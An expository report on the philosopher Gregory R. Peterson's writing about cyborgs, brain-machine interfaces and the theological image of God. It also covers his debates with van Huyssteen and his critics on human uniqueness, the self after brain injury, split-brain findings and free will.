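# Gregory R. Peterson on Cyborgs, Brain-Machine Interfaces and the Image of God

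## Peterson's article and the questions behind it

Gregory R. Peterson is a philosopher and theologian at South Dakota State University. According to an author biography from the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, he is professor of philosophy and religion there and director of the Ethics Lab, and his work has moved from religion and science to moral and political philosophy. His early work includes the book *Minding God* (2003), on theology and the cognitive sciences, the disciplines from neuroscience to anthropology that study how thinking works.

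In 2005 the theological journal *Dialog* published Peterson's article "Imaging God: Cyborgs, Brain-Machine Interfaces, and a More Human Future". As its title indicates, the article is about joining people to machines and what that means for the image of God, the teaching that God made human beings in God's own image. The article's text was not available for this report, so the account of Peterson's views comes from his other papers.

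Peterson had explained a year earlier why a theologian should care about such things, in *What Does Silicon Valley Have to Do with Jerusalem?* (2004), a paper adapted from the opening chapter of *Minding God*. He observes that theology is officially about God, but in practice much of it is about what human beings are and how they can be saved. The sciences of the mind bear on both questions. The futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec expect people to download their consciousness onto computers and so gain a kind of immortality, which Peterson sees as a doctrine of salvation that ends in a technological paradise. He argues that theologians can no longer make claims about human nature in isolation from research on minds, brains and other animals. He grants that it is pertinent to object that such forecasts are religion passing for science, but thinks the objection risks missing this larger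 point.

### Cyborgs and brain-machine interfaces

Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space*, an article on space travel. They thought that sealing an astronaut inside a bubble of earthly air was a poor plan, like a fish taking a little water along to live on land, and proposed altering the astronaut's body instead. Their example was a small pump capsule that sits under the skin and releases a drug at a slow, steady rate, which researchers had already tried in rats and rabbits. With a sensor added, the capsule becomes part of a control loop that measures blood pressure, compares it with a target suited to conditions in space, and adjusts the dose according to the difference. Clynes and Kline wanted all of this to run without the astronaut's attention. They thought that someone who had to keep making adjustments to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine",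 with no freedom to explore and think.

The word "cyborg" now has a wider sense and refers to any organism with a technical device built into it so that the two work as one system. By that definition, Geertsema (2006) notes in *Cyborg*, people with pacemakers or cochlear implants have been cyborgs for some time. In 1985 the cultural critic Donna Haraway also used the term politically, as a symbol of the claim that old divisions, including the one between organism and machine, no longer hold. Geertsema, a philosopher, rejects that claim because doctors who want to fit an implant safely have to consider how a living body will react and how the patient will cope emotionally, both of which distinguish a patient from a machine. The argument seems right, but it is less conclusive for a device that takes part in speech or thought than for a pacemaker.

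A brain-machine interface, also called a brain-computer interface, is a device that passes signals between a brain and a machine. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed in all four limbs in a swimming accident at twenty-two, became the first person to receive the implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. *Homo Prostheticus*, an essay in the bioethics periodical *Dignitas*, describes the procedure. Surgeons drill through the skull and place a coin-sized electronic hub over the surface of the brain. A robot then sews sixty-four flexible threads into the cortex, avoiding the arteries. Electrodes on the threads record activity in the area that governs intended hand movements, and software translates the recordings into commands, so Arbaugh can move a computer cursor by thinking about it.

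This kind of implant fits the 1960 definition rather badly, because Clynes and Kline wanted a device that works unnoticed, and Arbaugh's does nothing useful until he intends something.

### Implants in 2005 and in 2026

*Terminator or Super Mario* (Herzfeld, 2005), published in *Dialog* the same year as Peterson's article, surveyed existing devices. None of the devices it listed turned brain activity into words. More than 40,000 people used cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses sent to the auditory nerve, and another 250 had an implant that delivers the signal to the brainstem. Electrodes deep in the brain limited the tremors of Parkinson's disease and helped treat depression. A team at the University of Pennsylvania had developed a retinal implant that could detect motion, such as a person shaking their head.

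*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that does. The participant is a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It had left him paralysed and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that drives the muscles of speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then assembles the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. A synthetic voice, trained to match how he sounded before the illness, can read the sentence aloud.

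He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and he kept a full-time job. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right. Accuracy was lower in daily use. He rated about 53% of his sentences as exactly right at the first attempt, corrected another 13%, and called 26% mostly correct, which leaves roughly 8% wrong. The "mostly correct" category was loose and included the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The results come from only one man. Wires run through his scalp to a cart of computers, and his care partners need about twenty minutes a day to set the system up.

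Larger trials are beginning. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman reported in November 2026 that Neuralink had announced approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The company reports more than 30 participants so far and has indicated that people with ALS may be eligible. The approval covers only the trial, and the implant remains experimental.

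When a language model picks the most likely words, the resulting sentence may not really be the speaker's, a problem that hearing implants did not raise. *Homo Prostheticus* warns that future interfaces may blur whether the person or the computer started an action. The man in the trial by Card and colleagues could partly address this problem because he saw each sentence on the screen, and he corrected more than 23,000 of them.

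### Therapy, enhancement and transhumanism

He and Arbaugh use their implants for therapy, which means restoring a lost or impaired ability. The most familiar therapeutic device is the cochlear implant. Enhancement means raising an ability above the normal human level. Herzfeld's example is BLEEX, an exoskeleton from Berkeley that fits over the legs and lets the wearer carry more than they could unaided. Herzfeld points out that a mule also helps people carry more; BLEEX is new because it connects directly to the wearer's body.

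BLEEX is worn outside the body, and few people have chosen enhancements inside the skull. Herzfeld offers some reasons. A soldier with implanted night vision would still have it after leaving the army, and could lose ordinary sight if the operation went wrong. People also fear losing control or their sense of self. The speech implant is far from being an enhancement, since ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, nearly three times the implant's average. Still, the boundary between therapy and enhancement depends more on how a device is used than on its hardware. A chip that restores vision might in principle also be built to detect infrared light.

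Some people would welcome that. Campbell and Walker (2005), in *Religion and Transhumanism*, describe transhumanism as the view that humans should use technology to remake human nature, or at least should be free to. Walker, who is sympathetic, argues that the method of improvement makes no moral difference. People spend years in school to become wiser and years in training to become fitter, and transhumanists think they should change their biology if that would achieve the same end. If Walker is right, the distinction between therapy and enhancement matters little morally. But the method may matter more than Walker allows, because a brain implant, unlike schooling, requires surgery and leaves a device to remove if the person regrets it.

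Musk has similar hopes for Neuralink. In *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh for *LIFE*, Vance presents Musk as expecting humans and machines to become one.

In 2005 theologians and transhumanists had only just begun talking to each other. Campbell and Walker date the start of the conversation to 2003, when a group at a seminar on Christianity and the sciences in Oxford invited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then president of the World Transhumanist Association, to discuss the movement's ideals. In its working paper, the group found some common ground, such as the desire for eternal life and a perfected self, but objected to the idea of fallible people engineering their own grace. A conference in Toronto followed in August 2004. It went well enough until the open discussion, when several transhumanists talked about how to manipulate believers out of their supposed ignorance.

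### Four readings of the image of God

The doctrine of the image of God rests on very little text. In Genesis 1:26 God proposes to make humankind "in our image" and to give it dominion over the fish, the birds and the other animals; the next verse adds that God created them male and female. Søes notes in *Image of God (Imago Dei)*, an encyclopaedia entry on the doctrine, that the Bible rarely mentions the image after that. Theologians have therefore had to work out what the image consists in, and most of their answers now fall under four readings. Several of the people who proposed these readings never saw a brain implant, so what each reading implies for a person who has one must partly be inferred.

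On the substantive reading, the image is a property people have, most often reason. This was the dominant view for most of Christian history, and a standard representative is Thomas Aquinas, who placed the image in the intellectual nature of human beings. Arbaugh's implant would make no difference here, since it lets him move a cursor but does not change his reasoning. An implant that improved memory or calculation would be harder to account for, because if reason comes in degrees, its user might seem to bear more of the image than other people. *Homo Prostheticus* makes a similar objection, that abilities vary from person to person and the Bible does not define the image by them. A follower of Aquinas can answer that the image lies in having a rational nature at all, however well or badly a person exercises it. On that view, people with brain injuries still bear the image, and no implant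 could increase it.

The functional reading defines the image of God as the task of acting as God's representatives on earth. Herzfeld traces it to a 1915 proposal, developed by the Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad, that "image of God" was originally a royal title. Ancient kings set up statues of themselves in provinces they could not visit, and von Rad thought God had similarly placed human beings on earth as a sign of his rule. An implant that lets a paralysed man work and write to his colleagues gives him back some of the means to carry out this task. But the reading makes it hard to say how he bore the image before the operation, when he could do so little. This is less of a problem for von Rad's version than for a cruder one, because a title or a statue's place depends on whoever grants it, not on what the holder or the statue does.

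Philip Hefner extends the functional idea with the phrase "created co-creator", his term for a creature whom God made to take part in creating. In a lecture for Metanexus, *The Created Co-Creator Meets Cyborg*, he treats the cyborg and the co-creator as related images because both join things that people usually keep apart. On this account, medicine already helps create human bodies and minds, and building an implant would itself be a way of exercising the image of God. Hefner also warns in the lecture that the cyborg can stand for domination, with people reduced to material for technical manipulation.

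The Swiss theologian Karl Barth, the main modern source of the relational reading, held that the image exists in relationships with God and with other people, not in a capacity for them. He took the plural in "Let us make" as a reference to the Trinity, a God who contains relationship, and thought people image God when they enter into relationship themselves. For Barth, relating to someone is very bodily and includes looking them in the eye, speaking and hearing, and giving help. A speech implant does well by this standard, because it lets a man who could hardly make himself understood talk with his family again. It would not matter in itself how advanced the device is. Herzfeld, who argues from this reading, accepts implants that restore sight or hearing and objects to those that enhance.

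In the eschatological reading (from the Greek for "last things"), the image is something people are still becoming and that God will complete. Peters (2018), in *"Imago Dei", DNA, and the Transhuman Way*, calls his version "proleptic", or anticipatory, because the future has yet to determine who we are as human beings. On this view the person is unfinished, and an implant neither supplies the image nor spoils it. Of the four readings, this one sounds most like transhumanism, which also looks forward to a transformed humanity, but the two differ over who does the transforming.

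Each of these readings may apply only up to a certain degree of change in human beings. An essay from the Henry Center argues that beings so heavily modified that they formed a new species would not bear the image unless they had dominion, shared in Adam's condition and were called by God to salvation in Christ. Today's implants do not change anyone nearly that much. *Uniqueness, the Image of God, and the Problem of Method*, Peterson's response to the theologian Wentzel van Huyssteen's book on human evolution, takes a different approach to the image and focuses on whether human beings are unique at all.

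## What Peterson means by the image of God

Van Huyssteen's book, *Alone in the World?* (2006), grew out of a lecture series in Edinburgh and considers Christian teaching on the image of God alongside evidence from fossils, language and cave art. Peterson admires the book and recommends its chapter on the history of the doctrine, but he disagrees with how van Huyssteen decides what the image is. Peterson's 2008 paper is a critique, so most of his own view appears there as objections and questions. His positive proposal is in a 1999 paper.

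Van Huyssteen wants to stay close to what "image of God" meant to its first Hebrew readers. He starts from the royal title behind the functional reading, which makes human beings responsible for creation. He also accepts the view of some scholars of the Hebrew scriptures that the phrase implies a physical likeness, so that the human form itself is part of the image. He rejects the substantive and relational readings as too abstract and unfaithful to the biblical texts.

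### How far scripture settles the question

Peterson finds this very conservative because it lets the oldest layer of a tradition overrule everything later. He compares it to *sola scriptura*, the Protestant principle of relying on scripture alone. He gives scripture a looser role, as "inspiration, prototype, and permission". In his view, readers encounter God in the Bible, and this frees them to think and feel things they otherwise might not. The encounter can also be a struggle, and a reader may sometimes have to reject what a passage implies, or set it aside for the time being, because of other passages, lived experience or later theology. Peterson thinks the biblical writers could be inspired and still get things wrong, in theology as well as in science and history.

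On this view, the Hebrew meaning allows people to think of the image as royal representation but does not require it. Peterson suggests they decide whether to do so by asking whether the reading is fruitful, whether it coheres with the rest of theology, whether it fits the wider body of scripture, and whether it deepens our understanding of the human condition or makes it shallower.

Peterson does not rank these tests or explain what to do when they conflict, and "fruitful" is loose enough that most theologians could claim it for their own reading. But someone outside the tradition can use at least some of the tests, which is their advantage over an appeal to origins. This matters to Peterson, who holds in his 2004 paper on Silicon Valley that theologians, like other scholars, must be able to answer the question "Why would anyone believe that?" By 2008 he thinks they must also explain why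 anyone should remain in their tradition.

Peterson also doubts that the original meaning and the later ones conflict as much as van Huyssteen supposes. If bearing the image means acting as God's representative, then reason and relationship may be prerequisites, just as an ambassador must be able to think and deal with other people. This suggestion is attractive because it would make three of the four readings parts of one account instead of rivals. But it brings back the familiar difficulty that newborn babies and people with severe dementia cannot act as representatives either. Peterson raises the idea only as a question and does not discuss such cases. He could perhaps answer that humanity represents God as a community, which needs reason and relationship, but not in every member.

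### The human body and the image

Peterson's sharpest objection is that if having a human body puts people in God's image, God would seem to have a human body too, or something like one. He considers this anthropomorphism very implausible, and it raises the question of which sex God's body would be. He suspects that earlier theologians avoided the idea because they saw this problem, even if scripture gave some ground for it. If God has no such body, it is hard to see what the human body could be an image of. Peterson mentions that van Huyssteen's view could suggest a strong form of panentheism, the belief that the world exists within God. That would not help much, since a God whose body was the universe would still not have arms and legs.

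The objection is strong against the idea that people share God's shape, but weaker against the claim that people need bodies to represent God, for instance by feeding someone or tending a field. The royal statues von Rad had in mind could represent a king even if the sculptor had never seen his face.

Peterson would also like more attention to New Testament texts that speak of becoming and not only of being. *The Evolution of Consciousness and the Theology of Nature* (Peterson 1999) cites one of them, 2 Corinthians 3:18, in which Paul describes believers as changing into the image of the Lord. Peterson takes the verse to mean that the image is something people become, not something they already are. This puts him near the eschatological reading, and in 2008 he regrets that van Huyssteen dismisses two of its defenders, Wolfhart Pannenberg and LeRon Shults.

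If the image of God were only something people become, Genesis 9:6 would be hard to explain, because it condemns murder on the ground that the victim already bears the image. A promise about what people will one day be is a weaker reason not to kill them now. By 2008 Peterson presents the texts about becoming as a way to broaden van Huyssteen's account, so the image can be both something people already bear and something they are still becoming.

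### Whether only humans bear the image

In his 1999 paper, Peterson argues against the idea of a *locus humanus*, his term for the one mental trait that is supposed to separate humans from every other animal. Philosophers and theologians have usually said this trait is reason, language, consciousness or self-consciousness, and have often identified it with the image of God. Peterson's evidence against the idea comes largely from two animals.

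Alex, an African grey parrot trained by the researcher Irene Pepperberg, had words for seven colours, five shapes and more than thirty items. When Pepperberg's team showed him two objects and asked what was the same or different about them, he had to name the right category, such as colour or material. He was correct in 76.7% of trials and did slightly better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to use symbols on a keyboard by watching his adoptive mother's lessons without taking part in them. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh later tested him on 660 spoken requests, many deliberately odd, such as putting the paint in the potty. He carried out 72% of them accurately, compared with 66% for a child aged one and a half.

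Peterson acknowledges the limits of this evidence. As far as anyone could tell, Alex could not combine words grammatically, and nobody had repeated the work with other parrots. Kanzi could not do calculus, though Peterson notes that many people struggle with it too. The results make it hard to claim that reason and language are simply present in humans and absent in all other animals, though they do not show that animals have human minds.

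Peterson proposes that nature as a whole is in the image of God, not only humans and some clever animals. The created world should carry traces of its creator, much as a trained listener can recognise Mozart from a few bars. He finds these traces in the world's goodness and order, and in the emergence of conscious creatures that love and create. Human beings are still in the image "preeminently (to date)", and they have a responsibility to care for the rest of nature.

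The animal evidence does not force this conclusion. It counts against Aquinas's view, which, as Church Life Journal's *Hominins, Apes, and the Imago Dei* notes, depends on a comparison between species. Someone who holds the functional reading can accept all the evidence about Kanzi and still say that God gave the task to humans. As *Are Animals Made in God's Image?* points out, Genesis never says that only humans bear the image, but that omission is a poor argument for including animals. Peterson's proposal also has a drawback. If sediment and sea slugs image God, we learn less about people in particular from the phrase, and theologians need another way to explain humans' special responsibility.

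In 2008 Peterson softens this proposal to a doubt, asking how the image can be all-or-nothing if chimpanzees, wolves and perhaps dolphins have complex social lives and even some symbolic communication. Our extinct relatives raise the same problem, since anyone who holds the all-or-nothing view has to say when they crossed the threshold. Van Huyssteen follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in treating symbolic thought as a radical break, and he sees evidence of it in the cave art that appeared about 40,000 years ago. Peterson accepts that symbolic thought was a major transition, but he finds its moral and theological significance far from clear.

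Later work on human origins has strengthened this doubt. Moritz (2012), in *Human Uniqueness, the Other Hominids, and "Anthropocentrism of the Gaps"*, argues that several other hominid species lived alongside early modern humans and shared their language, technology and religious awareness. He thinks scholars have missed this because they assume humans are unique when they interpret gaps in the fossil record. He traces the habit partly to the biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr, who held that only one hominid species had existed at any one time. Moritz calls the evidence incontestable, which is too strong for religious awareness, because fossils can't show whether a species prayed. But even one other species with some of these abilities would make the threshold hard to place.

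Not everyone has come to share Peterson's view. In *The Imago Dei as the Mind of Jesus Christ*, Carter draws on neuroscience to argue, against the theologian David Clough, that the image is uniquely human. Peterson grants in 2008 that van Huyssteen may turn out to be right.

Claims of human uniqueness usually concern animals, but Peterson notes, without elaborating, that they could also concern alien life or artificial intelligence, neither of which van Huyssteen explores. In 2004 he had approached the subject through Deep Blue, the computer that won a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in a rematch a year later. Many people consoled themselves that the machine only searched through positions and could do nothing but play chess. Peterson thought much of this was accurate, but also a sign of how much people stake on their mental abilities. The second point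 doesn't apply to today's language models, which can do many different things. If a theologian defines the image of God by an ability, a machine with that ability raises the same question as Kanzi.

Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, instead connects the image of God with the religious and ethical stories that people live out and tell, and uses AI designed to show empathy as a case study for the claim that humans have a unique role in those stories. Capable AI threatens human uniqueness less if that uniqueness depends on a role rather than an ability, but it still needs to be explained why AI could not take the role.

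### Van Huyssteen's reply

In *Primates, Hominids, and Humans* (2008), his reply to Peterson and three other critics in the same issue of the journal *Zygon*, van Huyssteen rejects the charge of *sola scriptura*. He says the principle works for him more as a literary principle than a theological one. He argues that readers should interpret the phrase "image of God" against its Babylonian and Akkadian background, and that royal readings therefore take precedence over abstract readings that ignore the text. This is a fair defence of how he establishes what the phrase meant. But Peterson asked whether theologians should adopt that meaning once they have established it, and they cannot decide that using a literary principle.

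Van Huyssteen does better in showing that his account goes beyond bodily form and kingship. He connects the image with Genesis 3:22, where God says that the humans have become "like one of us, knowing good and evil," and uses the verse to develop an account of people as moral beings. He sees human beings less as a mirror that reflects God than as a prism that spreads God's presence through many kinds of responsibility, including care for people on the margins. This is a strength by Peterson's last test, which is whether a reading deepens our understanding of the human condition. Van Huyssteen could also have used the verse to meet Peterson's request for more on becoming, although the humans in it become like God after an act of disobedience.

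Peterson had also complained that the book left God's part in evolution unclear. Van Huyssteen now says plainly that God creates through evolution and that the process has a direction. This gives Peterson the statement of commitment he had asked for, but it doesn't explain how God acts.

Van Huyssteen does not directly answer Peterson's question about the body. Peterson had asked whether the image depends on the specifically human form, on embodiment of any kind, or on our being "embodied spiritual beings". Van Huyssteen agrees to the last phrase and moves on, never saying whether God has a body. But he concedes more than he seems to notice. If what counts is being both bodily and spiritual, the human shape doesn't matter in itself, and another creature could in principle qualify.

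Peterson's best material on animals is in his reply to another critic, the anthropologist Barbara King. There he accepts that humans differ from other primates in degree and not in kind, and he draws on the primatologist Frans de Waal, who finds the building blocks of morality in the empathy and peacemaking of apes and monkeys. He even expects precursors of religion in other primates and in hominids. This largely answers the complaint that he had neglected animal research. But it makes it harder to avoid the question of whether the image of God is all or nothing, because he does not explain why the abilities should come in degrees and the image should not. He does not discuss artificial intelligence at all, on the reasonable grounds that one book can only cover so much.

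### A restored voice and an extended one

Peterson's 2008 paper does not discuss implants, so the following case is an inference from it. His tests are meant for interpretations of the image of God, not for devices, but a case can show which interpretations hold up when a device changes what someone can do.

Suppose a woman loses her speech to ALS, and an implant like the one tested in the man with the same disease lets her speak again at a normal conversational pace. Years later, an upgrade far beyond anything available today lets her speak languages she never learned and hold a dozen conversations at once.

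Before the operation she can still think, and she can relate to people by looking at them and holding their hands. A theologian who made reason and relationship prerequisites for the image would have no grounds to say she had lost it. Someone who had never had language would be a harder case. Wildman (2008), in *Hand in Glove*, faults van Huyssteen for making language so central to human uniqueness, since people with little or no language can still be gifted artists and appreciate symbols. Van Huyssteen replies that his account of the image explicitly includes people who cannot have normal relationships and people in vegetative states. Peterson's tests favour including them, because a reading that made a person's standing depend on whether her larynx works would give a rather shallow view of human life and fit badly with the rest of scripture. In Exodus, Moses protests that he is slow of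 speech, and God sends him anyway, with his brother Aaron to speak for him.

The restored voice raises few problems on either the functional or the relational reading of the image of God. Peterson's objection to locating the image in the human form removes the reason to ask whether electrodes and a synthetic voice damage the image.

The upgrade is a harder problem for Peterson. If the image is not all-or-nothing, it may come in degrees, and the worry about implants that improve reason then applies to her speech as well. In the 1999 paper, Peterson resists ranking creatures by ability. He notes that an adult bonobo trained in language is more intelligent than a human infant, and asks whether it is arrogant to assume that greater intelligence makes humans more like God. If the image does come in degrees, he needs another account of what they measure.

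*Being Conscious of Marc Bekoff* (Peterson 2003), a later paper on animal minds, offers a partial answer. Peterson distinguishes two ways an ability might matter morally. It might mark its owner's status, which he thinks dubious, or it might bring particular rights and duties because of what it enables its owner to do. It makes no sense to give animals the vote, for example, because they cannot take part in that kind of freedom. By the same reasoning, the woman's new powers of speech would not raise her rank, but they would give her new duties. She would have to be careful about making promises in a language she could not check for herself, and about whether she was paying attention to any of the dozen people talking to her. Peterson was writing about moral status, though, so applying the distinction to the image of God takes a further step.

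The texts about becoming may supply that step. If people grow into the image by imitating God, a working upgrade does not by itself make the woman more like God. She could use it to comfort a frightened stranger in his own language or to deceive twelve people at a time. Scripture as a whole does not simply approve or condemn such a power. At Babel God confuses the speech of people who have a single language and grand plans, while at Pentecost the apostles speak and foreigners each hear their own language. None of Peterson's tests makes the normal human range a limit in itself, so a theologian who wanted to accept the restored voice and refuse the upgrade would need another reason.

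## Peterson on the self and freedom when the brain is altered

That example relied on two assumptions, that the woman stays the same person and that she acts freely, whatever surgeons put in her brain. Peterson examined both in *Do Split Brains Listen to Prozac?* (2004), a paper adapted from a chapter of *Minding God*. Its evidence comes from injuries, surgery and drugs, so any conclusion about implants is an inference. Peterson argues that our sense of self is a construct that depends heavily on the kind of brain we have, and that human beings are "constrained to be free".

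Peterson opens with the quarrel between Erasmus and Luther that began in 1524. Erasmus asked how God could fairly judge people who were unable to choose the good. Luther answered that if people could do good unaided, they would not need the grace of Christ. Peterson thinks they partly meant different things by freedom. Erasmus was asking about metaphysical freedom, which concerns whether decisions come from the person or from outside forces. Luther cared most about freedom from sin, a new state of being that only God can bring about.

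### The self as a construct

One of Peterson's cases is H. M., whose surgeons removed brain tissue to stop his epileptic seizures. The seizures ended, but he could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Each time he asked after his uncle, he learned that his uncle had died and grieved again. He could still learn physical skills, but he didn't remember learning them. Peterson asks whether H. M. learned these skills or only his body did, and doubts that anyone can draw the line so sharply, since the self includes processes it is unaware of.

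The best-known evidence comes from split-brain patients. Surgeons cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to stop seizures from spreading. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and speech depends largely on the left half. Experimenters can therefore show something to one half alone by flashing it to one side while the patient looks straight ahead. In a 1972 study, patients saw a face that was half man and half woman. As Peterson tells it, they said they had seen a woman but pointed to the man with their left hand. In other experiments, researchers showed the word "Laugh" only to the right half. The patient laughed and, when asked why, gave a sincere but wrong explanation, joking about how the researchers made a living.

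Peterson reviews several interpretations without settling on one. The neuroscientist John Eccles thought the conscious self was located only in the left half of the brain, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett took the self to be a story that the brain keeps revising. Peterson also notes that most patients did not respond to things shown only to the right half. He concludes, more modestly, that many brain systems working together produce the unity we experience, and that damage to some of them can radically change who a person is. He compares the self to a surfer, who can steer only by responding to the water, but adds that the comparison is limited because a self cannot leave its brain the way a surfer can leave the sea.

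But Peterson gives no test for when an altered person is still the same person. He would call H. M. a person, though a "significantly diminished" one.

### Split-brain research today

Researchers still disagree about what the surgery does to consciousness. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review whose authors include people from opposing camps, concludes that the evidence cannot yet show whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. In its account of the 1972 study, which differs from Peterson's, patients who had to match the face to a sample mostly chose the half on the left, whichever hand they used. Their responses depended mainly on whether they were naming or matching the face, which makes it harder to treat the left hand's choices as those of a second mind.

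Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, argue for a single mind. They briefly showed a patient, DDC, two shapes and asked whether they were the same. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, but only guessed when there was one on each side. Even so, he was highly confident on 52% of the trials with a shape on each side, against 21% of the others. In a second experiment, he saw a shape and then a symbol telling him how to respond, and he could combine the two across the midline. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the surgery splits automatic processing but leaves conscious, deliberate processing unified. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one patient, but the confidence result does fit Peterson's view, because DDC felt that his view of the world was whole even when he could not combine its halves.

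Michael Gazzaniga, whose early experiments Peterson cites, takes the other side of the dispute. He is a co-author of *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), which reports on three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. One woman located all 26 touches when she answered with the touched hand, but only 4 of 30 when she had to answer with the other hand. When her right hand could not arrange some blocks into a square, she blamed her eyesight, and then her left hand completed most of the patterns easily. There were few trials, and one of the three patients did well with both hands on the blocks. A fourth patient, who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed no sign of division when the team tested him about six years after surgery.

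Peterson's claim holds whichever side of this dispute is right, since both agree that patients lose some of the integration that other people take for granted. He was careful not to claim that surgery turns one person into two, which would be much harder to defend. The fourth patient's case adds a point missing from Peterson's paper, that a unified self may depend on the brain and still need surprisingly little of the usual wiring, perhaps because the brain reorganises itself over the years.

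### Emotion and decisions

When a student claims to be completely free, Peterson sometimes orders the student to be happy or to fall in love, which nobody can do on command. He thinks this limit matters because emotions do much to define who we are, and because people can't make sensible decisions without them.

For the second point, Peterson relies on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman, survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. He could still reason, but he became so unreliable that he could not keep a job. Damasio's patients with similar damage do well on intelligence tests and can explain the right thing to do, but they fail to apply this to their own lives. Damasio proposed that healthy people rely on "somatic markers", bodily feelings that past experience has attached to their options.

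He and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game. Players drew from four decks without knowing that some paid better than others. Healthy players soon learned to prefer the better decks, and skin measurements showed that they developed an emotional response to drawing from the worst ones. The patients reacted to each win and loss but never developed this learned response, and they ran up debts of play money.

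Researchers now dispute why the patients lose. In the original game, a bad deck can look good at first because its large losses come late. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that people with this kind of damage are poor at changing their behaviour when a good option turns bad, which could explain the results without somatic markers. Another version of the game puts the punishments first and delays the rewards. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients still preferred the bad decks in this version, so they were not simply chasing quick rewards. But they may still have had trouble changing their behaviour, because the good decks now look bad at first. Peterson can still say that intact reasoning is not enough to run a life. His stronger claim, that emotion is integral to rational decisions,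 depends more on Damasio's explanation.

Peterson takes the Prozac in his title from the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, some of whose patients called themselves "better than well" on the drug. People who had been shy all their lives began to enjoy company and take risks. Peterson grants that the evidence is anecdotal and that the drugs do not work for everyone. He doubts that a pill would have been a better answer to the turmoil Augustine suffered before his conversion, because brain chemistry does not set a person's priorities. But he insists that the conversion was a biological change as well as a spiritual one, so a full account of salvation must include the body. If he is right, theologians cannot dismiss a change in someone's character merely because it came through the brain.

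### How constraint makes freedom possible

Peterson uses "constrained to be free" to mean that the brain's fixed structures give people what freedom they have. People can recognise a friend's face because they have particular brain tissue, and someone who loses that tissue can do less. He says much the same about language and empathy.

Peterson rejects the argument that we are unfree since our brains decide for us, because it assumes that the brain is something other than the person. By the same reasoning, a follower of Descartes could say he is unfree because his soul determines everything he does.

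He responds similarly to Benjamin Libet's experiment, in which people flexed a finger whenever they liked and noted when they decided to. The decision came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a characteristic brain signal had begun some 350 milliseconds before the decision. This seemed to show that conscious decisions have no effect. Following the philosopher Owen Flanagan, Peterson replies that the participants had already listened to the instructions and agreed to take part, presumably consciously. That gives consciousness a part in the whole episode, but not necessarily in the decision Libet was timing.

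### Spezio's objection

The journal *Zygon* printed this paper in 2004 with two responses to *Minding God*. In one of them, *Freedom in the Body*, Michael Spezio (2004) accuses Peterson of compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Spezio, a psychology researcher and Presbyterian minister who wrote about brain-machine interfaces a year later, reads Peterson as saying that our decisions are free because they arise within us, even though physical causes determine them. The only exception comes at the end of the book, where Peterson hopes for a transformation that God will bring about. Spezio takes this to mean that people will be truly free only then, and calls the position "eschatologically limited compatibilism".

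He thinks this is a problem for most Christian theologies, which require people to have a real choice now. If causes outside people's control determine what they do, it is harder to blame evil on human choices, and Erasmus's question about fair judgement arises again. Gaining freedom at the end of time does not help, because the acts that God judges are already done by then. Compatibilists say that a person is responsible for a decision if the world would have gone differently without that person. Spezio reports their opponents' objection that the world would also have gone differently without volcanoes, which we do not hold responsible for anything.

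Spezio agrees with Peterson that quantum physics offers little help, because quantum effects in the brain fade far faster than a nerve cell can fire. He instead draws on the philosopher William James and on Barth to distinguish the "I", "You" and "She/He" perspectives on a human being. He argues that causal explanation belongs to the third, the detached view that scientists adopt for their experiments, and should not override the experience of choosing or of holding someone else responsible.

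This protects the experience of freedom but doesn't show that the experience is accurate, since the patient who laughed on command also thought he knew why he was laughing.

### Bielfeldt's questions and Peterson's replies

The second critic, Dennis Bielfeldt, was a colleague of Peterson's at South Dakota State. In *Three Questions about Minding God* (2004), he asks whether Peterson thinks theology states facts, what cognitive science in particular offers theology, and whether that science helps anyone understand how God acts.

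If theology states facts, brain science can count as evidence against the part of the tradition that taught an immortal soul. But philosophers had already largely abandoned that kind of soul, and Bielfeldt wonders what cognitive science adds. He also cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argues that mental states can cause things only if they reduce to physical states. Peterson wants to avoid that reduction. If every mind must run on something physical, God depends on the physical world. But if God's mind is an exception, the dualism that Peterson rejects for human beings applies to God.

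In his reply, *Minding Minding God* (2004), Peterson says that theology does make claims about reality. He values cognitive science mainly because it gives a fairly unified account of human nature, and a doctrine of salvation needs an account of what people are being saved from. He could have used his own evidence more fully. A general theory that the mind depends on the brain would not have predicted that H. M. could lose one kind of memory and keep another, and such details matter for judging what an injury or an implant has done to someone. On God's mind, he answers that theologians have long limited how literally they call God a person, but he admits that more work is needed, and Bielfeldt's dilemma remains unresolved.

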